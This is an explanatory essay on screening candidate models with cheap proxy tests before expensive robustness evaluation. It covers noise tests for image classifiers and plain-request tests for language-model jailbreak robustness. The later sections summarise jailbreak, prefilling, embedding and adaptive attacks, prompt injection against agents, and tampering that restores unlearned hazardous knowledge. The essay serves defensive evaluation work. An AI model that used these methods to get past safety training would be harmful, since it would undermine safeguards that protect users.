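The attacks in step 2 also count towards the final comparison. Step 3 includes clean accuracy because it takes no extra computation and ranked Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks better than noise accuracy did. If it ranks the sample as well as noise accuracy does, the noise test adds nothing. Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, make a similar recommendation for scores that rank untrained networks, because parameter count beat most of the scores they tried.

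### Three measures of agreement

Here are invented results for five settings.

| Setting | Noise accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Rank in noise | Rank under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 75% | 42% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 34% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 65% | 36% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 60% | 28% | 5 | 5 |

Five settings make ten pairs, and the two tests rank the settings in the same order in every pair except A–B and C–D, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

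Spearman's coefficient uses the difference d between each setting's two ranks. Without ties, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of settings. Four settings here are one place out, so Σd² = 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Pearson's coefficient uses the accuracies themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. To calculate it, we subtract each column's average (70 and 36) from its values, multiply the two remainders for each setting and add up the products, which gives 150. We then square the remainders, add up the squares in each column, and divide 150 by the square root of the product of the two sums, √(250 × 120), which gives 0.87.

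The same five settings therefore give 0.6, 0.8 or 0.87 depending on the coefficient, so only coefficients of the same kind can be compared. Pearson's coefficient can also be below 1 when the order is perfect. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* shows two quantities that always rise together but have a Pearson coefficient of 0.78 because their relation is curved. The relation between noise accuracy and adversarial accuracy may well be curved too, since noise accuracy levels off near clean accuracy at low noise. A screen only needs the order, so a rank correlation is the better choice.

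### How little a few settings prove

If the noise scores were unrelated to robustness, all 120 possible orders of five settings would be equally likely. One order matches the attack's order exactly, four reverse one pair of settings, and nine reverse two pairs. Only these 14 orders have a τ of at least 0.6, so a useless noise test would do at least as well as the one in the table about 12% of the time.

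A larger sample makes such luck rare, but estimating the size of the correlation precisely takes a much larger one. The last column below gives the usual approximate 95% interval around a measured Pearson coefficient of 0.7.

| Settings attacked | Chance of τ ≥ 0.6 from a useless test | Interval for a Pearson coefficient of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 8 | 1.6% | −0.01 to 0.94 |
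| 10 | 0.8% | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.37 to 0.87 |

With ten settings, the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to very strong. The confidence intervals also assume that both scores are normally distributed across settings, which is unlikely when the developer has deliberately spread the settings out. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2025) examines how many observations are needed for an interval of a given width. By the approximation used here, estimating a correlation of 0.7 to within 0.1 either way takes about 100 settings, and a developer who can run the stronger attack on that many settings has little need for a screen.

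Doing better than a useless test is weak evidence that the noise test works. Researchers who evaluate search engines often use Kendall's τ to compare two ways of scoring the same systems. *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?* (Ferro, 2017) cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 even when the judgements of which documents were relevant were random. Two scores can agree because they share a component, and noise accuracy and adversarial accuracy both fall when clean accuracy is low.

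Many information retrieval researchers take a Kendall's τ of 0.9 or more as a sign that two rankings are equivalent, and a τ below 0.8 as a sign that they differ noticeably. In *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) found that decisions based on such thresholds were less reliable than people had assumed. A fixed pass mark for the noise test would probably be no more reliable.

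### What inflates or hides agreement

One very bad setting can inflate the correlation between noise and attack accuracy. Suppose four settings score 72%, 71%, 70% and 69% in noise, and 41%, 39%, 42% and 40% under attack. Kendall's τ and the Spearman and Pearson coefficients are all exactly zero. Now add a network whose training failed, so it gives every image the same label and scores 10% on both tests. The coefficients rise to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.996 respectively, although the noise test still can't rank the four useful settings.

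Outliers usually distort correlations less in larger samples, but they can still cause problems. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* added distant points to 100 unrelated observations. Moving a single point further away raised Pearson's coefficient but did not change Spearman's. Several distant points inflated both. The simplest protection is to drop any setting that fails the clean-accuracy condition before calculating the correlation.

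**A narrow range of settings.** The opposite problem arises when all the settings are about equally good. Djilani and colleagues attacked nine defended ImageNet networks. The networks that were more robust to AutoAttack were also more robust to black-box attacks, except among the best four. For four of their strongest networks, the table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded. MI-FGSM and TI-FGSM are transfer attacks based on FGSM.

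| Network | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 0.49% | 1.07% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.56% | 1.14% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 0.37% | 0.79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 0.63% | 0.97% |

MI-FGSM ranks four of the six pairs of networks in the same order as AutoAttack, and TI-FGSM ranks only two that way. The networks are so close that small differences decide the order.

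A developer can't remove the effect of the range, but it matters less when they compare several low-compute tests on the same settings. Ferro found that removing the worst systems changed the correlations but led to much the same conclusions about the measures as a whole. Reporting, for example, a τ of 0.5 for noise and 0.3 for clean accuracy is therefore more informative than reporting either number alone.

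**Ties.** When two settings have the same score, no test can order them correctly. The version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties is

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the tests agree, Q the number on which they disagree, and T and U the pairs tied in only one of the two rankings. If a strong attack reduces six of ten settings to zero, 15 of the 45 pairs are tied. Even a noise test that got the other 30 right would have a τ of only 0.82.

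Scores that differ by less than their measurement error are ties in practice, so it makes sense to count only pairs of networks with a clear gap. Strong attacks produce many such ties among networks with ordinary training because they push accuracy close to zero. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack pushed nearly all of these networks below 10% accuracy, so the main comparison used FGSM and PGD instead.

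If the developer runs the noise test and the attack on models trained with the same setting but different seeds, the seed differences lower the correlation between the two scores. When a quarter of the variance in each score comes from the seed, the measured correlation will be only 0.75, even if the scores would be perfectly correlated without seed effects. Averaging three seeds per setting for each test raises it to 0.9.

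If the developer runs both tests on the same trained copy of a network, a lucky seed can raise both scores, so their agreement partly reflects that copy rather than the setting. This is fine if the developer will use that copy, but misleading if they plan to retrain with the winning setting.

Some training methods vary far more between runs than others. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 21 versions of adversarial training, three times each. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which suggests that one of its three runs collapsed. Under 10-step PGD, its standard deviation was only 3.5 points. A developer with one run per setting could have ranked ELLE near the middle or at the bottom, depending on the run.

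It is sensible to try several noise levels and use the one that agrees best with the attack, but the agreement will look better than it is if it is measured on the same settings used to choose the level. With five settings, each noise level has a 12% chance of reaching a τ of 0.6 by luck. With five noise levels, the chance that at least one does so would be 46% if the levels were unrelated. They are closely related, so the true chance is between 12% and 46%. The developer should choose the level on some of the attacked settings and measure the agreement on the others.

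The same thing happens to the winner's adversarial accuracy. If eight settings all have a true accuracy of 45% and the developer attacks each on a different set of 1,000 images, the highest measured accuracy will average about 47%. Using the same images for every setting reduces the effect, but choosing on one set of images and reporting on another is still better. Pan and Yao did this within each training run, picking the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) on 1,000 images held out from the training data.

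### What the chosen setting loses

*Regret* and the share of the best settings kept measure how much robustness a developer loses by using the screen, which a correlation doesn't show. Regret is the adversarial accuracy of the best setting minus that of the best setting the screen keeps. *Extreme Algorithm Selection With Dyadic Feature Representation* (2020) defines it this way for choosing among algorithms. The share of the best settings kept is, for example, the fraction of the true top five that are also in the screen's top five. Ning and colleagues and *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search* (2025) use this measure because telling good networks apart matters more than telling bad ones apart.

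Pan and Yao's results show the difference, with 10-step PGD as the low-compute test and AutoAttack as the strong one. Across all 21 training methods, Kendall's τ between the two is 0.74. These are the seven methods with the highest PGD accuracy.

| Training method | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| LIET | 56.69% | 49.99% |
| FGSM-UAP | 56.49% | 49.44% |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.43% | 49.89% |
| FGSM-FUAP | 56.35% | 49.73% |
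| FGSM-CUAP | 56.30% | 49.55% |
| NU-AT | 55.33% | 50.10% |
| PGD-AT-WA | 55.05% | 50.49% |

Among the seven methods that score best on the Gaussian-noise test, τ is −0.33, so the test orders them slightly worse than chance. But these are also the best seven under AutoAttack. Keeping all seven would have discarded 14 worse methods with no regret. Keeping only five would have retained three of the true top five, with a regret of 0.5 points. Most developers would accept that loss despite the negative τ.

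A screen can also have a fairly high τ and still miss most of the best candidates. Ning and colleagues studied a way of scoring network designs that avoids training each one separately by having them all share the weights of one large network. In a very large set of designs, the scores had a τ of 0.51 with true performance, yet the top 5% by score contained only 31% of the true top 5%. In most of the sets they studied, the scores were better for identifying the worst designs than the best. A screen with this weakness can safely be used to reject the lowest-ranked settings but shouldn't be used to choose the best one.

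In the same experiment, when Ning and colleagues scored the designs by accuracy instead of loss, τ fell to 0.38 and the share of the top 5% kept fell to 14%, because the accuracies were closer together. Average loss on noisy images might therefore improve the noise test by separating settings with nearly equal noise accuracy. But loss also depends on how confident a network is, so it could be misleading when settings change confidence. The developer can calculate both scores from the same run and see which does better on the attacked sample.

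### A screen of 24 settings

Suppose a developer has trained a model at each of 24 settings, and the noise test predicted robustness well on the first sample. The developer keeps the eight models with the highest noise accuracy and attacks them all, then attacks four chosen at random from the 16 rejected.

If four of the 16 were better than the best of the eight, the four attacks would miss all of them with probability (12/16) × (11/15) × (10/14) × (9/13), or 27%, so the check would find at least one about 73% of the time. The table gives the chance for other cases.

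| Rejected settings better than the best one kept | Attack 4 of the 16 | Attack 8 of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 77% |
| 4 | 73% | 96% |
| 8 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Attacking four of the 16 rejected settings, chosen at random, usually reveals a screen that has gone badly wrong, but will probably miss a single excellent setting. Even if seven of the 16 were better, the four attacks would miss all seven 7% of the time.

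The developer should also check where the four rejected settings rank among the 12 attacked settings. If the noise test were useless, the best of the 12 would still be one of the eight kept settings two times out of three, and the screen would seem to have worked. In that case, all four rejected settings would land in the bottom half only 3% of the time, so that result would be much better evidence that the noise scores are informative.

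If one of the four beats the best kept setting by more than the measurement error, the developer should attack the remaining 12. This takes no more attacks in total than skipping the screen. If none does, the developer can take the best setting attacked so far, though one of the remaining 12 may be better.

The percentages hold only if the developer picks the four settings at random. By picking the four that just missed the cut, the developer would find more near misses but learn little about the bottom of the ranking, where an adversarially trained network can end up if noise-trained networks fill the top places. A developer who suspects a particular blind spot can attack one suspect setting in addition to the random four.

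### Compute with and without the screen

Running the screen and checking it takes 12 attacks instead of 24. The overall saving depends on how long training takes, since the developer has to train a model at each of the 24 settings before the noise test can reject any.

For adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the most robust method in Pan and Yao's table took about 7,000 seconds to train, or roughly two hours. At the speed Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured for their attacks, running AutoAttack on a robust network with all 10,000 test images takes roughly an hour and a quarter. The third row of the table uses the ResNet-18s that Attias and colleagues trained in 34 minutes each, with their Boundary Attack protocol extended to 10,000 steps. That attack takes eight times as long as the training, by a rough count of passes through the model.

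| Strong attack | Training 24 settings | Attacking all 24 | Attacking 12 | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 10,000 images | 48 hours | 30 hours | 15 hours | 19% |
| AutoAttack, 1,000 images | 48 hours | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 3% |
| Boundary Attack, 10,000 steps | 14 hours | 110 hours | 55 hours | 44% |

The noise test itself takes two or three minutes for all 24 settings at five noise levels, which is too little to matter.

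Based on the second row, the developer could skip the noise test and attack all 24 settings on 1,000 images, which takes three hours, then attack the best four on all 10,000, which takes another five. That is eight hours of attacks instead of 15, and the ranking comes from the attack the developer cares about. At 45% accuracy, the standard error with 1,000 images is 1.6 points, so the small sample can misrank settings with similar accuracy but will rarely miss one that is far better than the rest. For this kind of network, I would prefer this approach to a noise screen.

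The noise test is more useful when the attack takes much longer than training, as the long Boundary Attack does. It also saves more time when the same trained models are tested against several attacks.

### Screening in stages

Instead of going straight from noise to the full attack, a developer can add a short PGD attack in between. With 24 settings, the stages might look like this:

- Run the noise test on all 24 and keep 16.
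- Run 20 steps of PGD on the 16, which takes about a minute each, and keep six.
- Run AutoAttack on the six, and on two random rejects from each earlier stage.

This comes to ten full attacks, or about 12.5 hours. The random rejects now provide a check on both cuts, though a very light one, with only two from each stage.

The middle stage can run more attack steps if the attack stops once further steps would find nothing new. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) note that current best practice calls for thousands of PGD steps. Under the max norm, the search can return to an image it has already visited and then repeat the same cycle. Their method detects the cycle and stops, which gives exactly the same robustness estimate with far less compute.

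Running 20-step PGD takes only a minute per setting here, so the developer could also run it on all 24 and use the noise scores only to flag possible masked gradients. The noise test saves more time when there are many more networks to rank. If each of the 24 training runs saves a checkpoint after each of 100 epochs (passes through the training data), there are 2,400 networks. Testing them all at one noise level would take about 40 minutes, compared with about 36 hours for 20-step PGD. The developer could then stop weak runs early, saving both training and attack time.

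Stopping weak runs early is a form of multi-fidelity tuning. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as using quick, approximate signals to guide the search, while still judging settings by their results at the full budget. HyperBand, a popular method, gives many settings a small training budget, discards the worst and gives the rest more.

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, added faster attacks to this approach. They varied up to nine hyperparameters for three networks and recorded results for 19,208 configurations, using about 50,000 GPU-hours. Their full setting was adversarial training with 20 steps of PGD. The faster versions made the training images with 10 or 5 steps of PGD, or with FGSM, which shortened the training itself.

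For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the median training time fell by 28% with 10 steps, 42% with 5 steps and 54% with FGSM. The table shows how well the errors of these faster versions correlated with those of the 20-step version across hyperparameter choices.

| Network and data | 5 or 10 PGD steps | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | above 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | above 0.8, mostly above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
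| ResNet-18, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | above 0.8, mostly above 0.9 | about 0.7 at a budget of 4/255, as low as 0.53 at 8/255 |

FGSM did worst at the larger budget, where the PGD accuracy of a network trained on it can suddenly collapse partway through training. The network's score then no longer reflects how good the hyperparameters are.

Mendes and colleagues then let taKG, an existing tuning program, vary both the number of PGD steps and the number of epochs in each trial. The program predicts how much information each possible trial would provide and how long it would take. They compared it with the same program varying only the epochs, and measured how quickly each found an equally good setting. Varying both was 2.1 times as fast on SVHN and 1.28 times as fast on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it took 22 hours instead of 32. It was also 3.7 times as fast as HyperBand on SVHN.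 Varying only the PGD steps worked worse than varying only the epochs, so attacks with fewer steps were useful alongside short training runs but did not replace them.

The gain was largest on SVHN, where the low-compute and full versions agreed least, and smallest on ImageNet, where they agreed most. Other differences between the datasets may explain this, but it is another reason to judge a low-compute test by the settings it finds and the time it saves. Mendes and colleagues did not try a noise test as one of the stages. Their configurations and results are public, but computing noise scores would require retraining the networks unless the saved weights are available. A developer who already tunes in stages could record a noise score at each checkpoint with almost no extra compute, then check whether using it to stop runs early would have stopped the right ones.

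## Cheap tests for language models

Attacks on language models take far longer than attacks on small image classifiers, so a quick test that predicts robustness well would save much more compute. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

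### Why Gaussian noise does not carry over

A tester can't add a little Gaussian noise to a sentence as they can to an image. Noise works on images because a pixel at brightness 0.50 looks almost the same as one at 0.51. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Each token's number is only a label, so tokens 500 and 501 can be unrelated words, and token 500.1 does not exist.

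Randomly swapping a few tokens in a prompt can change what the right response is. "How do I stab a balloon?" and "How do I stab a burglar?" differ by one word, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that neither norms nor edit counts capture meaning. Jailbreak research therefore has no agreed equivalent of the budget ε, and an attacker can write any prompt.

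They also argue that automated attacks on language models are weak and make the models look more robust than they are. At the time, human testers still did better than these attacks. Checking for a faulty attack by giving it an unlimited budget does not work on language models, because even unrestricted attacks could not break them without a lot of manual work.

Researchers have used two main substitutes for the noise test. The simpler one is to send the model harmful requests and count how often it complies. Because the requests are unaltered, this is closer to measuring clean accuracy than noise accuracy. The other is a gradient attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens. This attack is fast because embeddings, like pixels, can change by small amounts, but the altered embeddings usually match no real text. Shahani and Scheutz (2025) found in *Noise Injection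 Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* that Gaussian noise in the internal activations made most of the models they tested give more harmful answers, but they did not compare this effect with results under attack.

### Predicting six attacks from one plain request

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six published attacks on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. Together, the attacks used 727 prompts per request on each model, or more than seven million attempts in total. They counted a request as broken if any of its prompts got a harmful answer.

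The study compared the results of six attacks with those of three quick tests: plain requests, an attack on the embeddings, and prefilling, which supplies the start of the model's reply. On one data-centre GPU, the six attacks took 1,731 seconds per request, the embedding attack about 5 seconds, and the other two tests about one second. For all 300 requests, the six attacks take six days per model and the plain requests take five minutes.

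Of the three tests, plain requests best predicted how the models ranked under the six attacks. Across model families, their success rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and a Kendall's τ of 0.83 with the attacks' success rate. The other two tests had Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. This is surprising because plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the attacks broke almost completely.

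The same low rates made the plain request a poor guide to how high the attack success rate would be. If each of the 727 attempts succeeded independently with the same probability, a probability of 0.01% would break 7% of requests, 0.1% would break 52%, and 1% would break 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows how a tiny difference in the success rate of a single attempt can become a large difference under attack. The models can still keep the same order even when a straight line fits badly. The embedding attack and prefilling gave better linear fits, so they are more useful to a developer who wants to estimate the attack success rate.

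The result also held among versions of a single model, Llama 3 8B. Testing with plain requests ranked them at least as well as the other tests, but the Pearson coefficient was only 0.62 because several versions scored close to zero.

Beyer and colleagues say they tested only six attacks, and only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (though their list includes Phi-4, which has 14 billion). The models also ranged from very weak to fairly robust, which makes a high rank correlation easier to get.

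*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) allows a small independent check. It tested each model on 50 plain requests and 200 disguised ones (50 each of four kinds). For six of the models, the table gives the average result across the four kinds.

| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 37.5% |
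| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 35.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 23% |

Ranking the models by how often they comply with plain requests puts no pair in the wrong order, but it ties four of the 15 pairs, which lowers τ to 0.86. The three models that never complied with a plain request differ by almost ten points on the disguised ones.

### How many requests the plain test needs

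The embedding attack ranked Beyer and colleagues' models more accurately than plain requests did when the sample had fewer than about 50 requests, but less accurately when it had more. This is because a robust model complies with plain requests so rarely that a small sample often contains no successes, and every model with no successes gets the same score. Ordinary image networks have the same floor problem, except that here it affects the quick test. The table shows the chance of seeing no successes.

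| True success rate | 20 requests | 50 requests | 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 5% |

Beyer and colleagues expect tests to need more requests as models become more robust. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a test needs about 300 requests if the true success rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. At the speed they measured, running 3,000 plain requests would take less than an hour per model. Finding that many good requests may be harder, since most public sets contain between 100 and 500.

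Results from other models can make up for a small sample. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predicted the success rate of attacks on a new model from the rates for already-tested models that gave the most similar replies. They tried this on 79 models with 2,622 adversarial prompts. Using only 50 prompts, they combined the prediction with the new model's own measured rate to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of models. This scored 0.94, where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect result would score 1. The best combination gave the measured rate a weight of 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50, which fits the finding that a simple count becomes reliable at around 50 prompts.

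Results from a small random sample of attempts can also predict results from a larger one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicted how many requests would break the model within 1,000 random attempts each. With 50 attempts per request, the average error was 2.3 points, compared with 14.1 for a simpler method. With 200 attempts, the errors were 1.3 and 5.5.

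Both papers use a small test to predict the results of a larger test of the same kind, like using 100 noisy copies of an image to predict the error rate over 10,000. These predictions don't show how the model would do against an attacker who searches for its weaknesses.

### Judges and software settings

The success rate also depends on choices unrelated to the model's robustness. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B with different but reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and filtering of the attack's output. The success rate varied from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without the system message (the standing instructions that come before the conversation). Sampling error adds to this variation. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% interval is 42% to 58%.

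Deciding whether a language model's reply is harmful takes more judgment than checking an image classifier's label. Researchers mostly leave this decision to a judge, which is usually another language model. Across 5.3 million replies, two widely used judges gave attack success rates that differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Such differences can change a ranking. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the six models in the table according to the main judge, with an overall attack success rate of 18.4%, but the least safe according to a rule-based judge, with 40.8%.

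Judging errors matter more for an attack that makes many attempts than for a plain request, which is judged only once. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, and the errors were independent, an attack that made 727 attempts per request would appear to succeed on 52% of requests even if every reply were harmless. The *Fast Proxies* experiments reduce this risk by counting a success only when two judges agree. A developer should use the same judge, prompt format and precision for every setting, and read about a hundred of the replies by hand.

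### Checkpoints of one model during safety training

The closest parallel to screening settings is an experiment on how long to continue safety training. Beyer and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 1 and 300 steps of circuit-breaker training, which teaches a model to break off harmful replies. They then ran the quick tests and the six attacks on the resulting checkpoints.

The success rate of each of the three quick tests generally rose with that of the six attacks, and the relation was roughly linear. According to the paper's text, plain requests ranked the checkpoints significantly better than the other tests did, but according to the plot's caption, all three were similarly predictive. The correlation was also high for a different method, continuous adversarial training, but that comparison had only four checkpoints, and a random ordering of four would be exactly right one time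 in 24.

The number of training steps may predict robustness equally well, and it requires no testing. If robustness rises steadily during training, the step count orders the checkpoints from least to most robust. Testing with the plain request is more useful when training's effect on robustness is less obvious, such as when a developer varies the learning rate or the mix of training data. Beyer and colleagues did not test those cases.

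Running the six attacks on 24 checkpoints would take about 3,460 GPU-hours. Sending the plain requests to all 24 would take two hours, and attacking only 12 would then halve the attack time, saving about 72 days on one GPU.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested more checkpoints, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained in eight ways to forget hazardous biology knowledge. As a quick test, they made small changes to the embeddings or other internal values and measured how much knowledge came back. That amount correlated with how much the best of five prompt attacks recovered. The correlations were weaker for a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute.

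Brief further training of the model recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as much as the institute's attack on 60. This test tends to overstate weaknesses, whereas a noise test tends to miss them, so a version that withstands further training is a fairly safe choice. Few versions withstood it, and those that did so best had also lost much of their general ability.

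Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests and found no clear correlation with the prompt attacks. They attribute this to the small number of models. The 65 versions also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other.

### When the ranking reverses

The strongest evidence against using plain requests as a test comes from very small models. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters on plain requests and 11 attacks. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were less likely to comply with plain requests (Spearman −0.71) but more likely to comply under two of the more sophisticated attacks, Crescendo (+0.54) and SimpleAdaptive (+0.55).

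| Model | Plain requests | Crescendo | SimpleAdaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 14% | 37% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14% | 47% | 80% |
| MobiLlama-1B | 64% | 9% | 44% |
| Dolly-v2-3b | 76% | 27% | 27% |

Screening models with plain requests would keep Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 and reject the other two, which do much better under both attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker models do not understand the complicated prompts and reply with something irrelevant. Those models' replies to the attacks were indeed less relevant to the request. Their robustness is unhelpful, like that of an image classifier that gives every picture the same label.

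Compliance with plain requests still separated the models coarsely. The families that complied with fewer than 30% of plain requests had an average success rate below 40% over all the tests, while those that complied with more than half averaged above 50%. Most of the models in the *Fast Proxies* experiments were larger and probably capable enough to follow the attacks, which may explain why the ranking held up better there. As with clean accuracy for images, it makes sense to drop models that fail a basic test of ability before ranking the rest.

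A reversal can also happen between capable models. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four models that refused all 100 plain requests. They estimated each model's probability of giving a harmful reply, instead of looking only at its most likely reply. This separates models tied at zero harmful replies, much as average loss can separate image classifiers with the same accuracy. The probability averaged 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 21% for Mistral-7B. They then put each request into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest probability across the templates. This averaged 91% for both Qwen models and 78% for Mistral, so Mistral looked worst without an attack but did better than both Qwen models under attack. The same kind of estimate correlated with actual jailbreak success when it was made on the attack prompts themselves.

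### Attackers who adapt

The *Fast Proxies* experiments ran six attacks at their recommended settings on every model. Attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed much more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, with success rates above 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that had reduced a fixed attack's success almost to zero failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

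A screening test only has to rank models correctly, but there are signs that adaptive attacks change the ranking too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On one model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks were among those that did badly against adaptive ones, which succeeded up to 50% of the time.

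None of these papers reports a rank correlation between plain requests and adaptive attacks across many models, so the 0.94 figure applies only to non-adaptive attacks. If adaptive attacks succeed more than 90% of the time in nearly every setting, there is also little difference between settings left to predict. A developer who uses plain requests to choose between checkpoints should test the ranking against an adaptive attack before relying on it.
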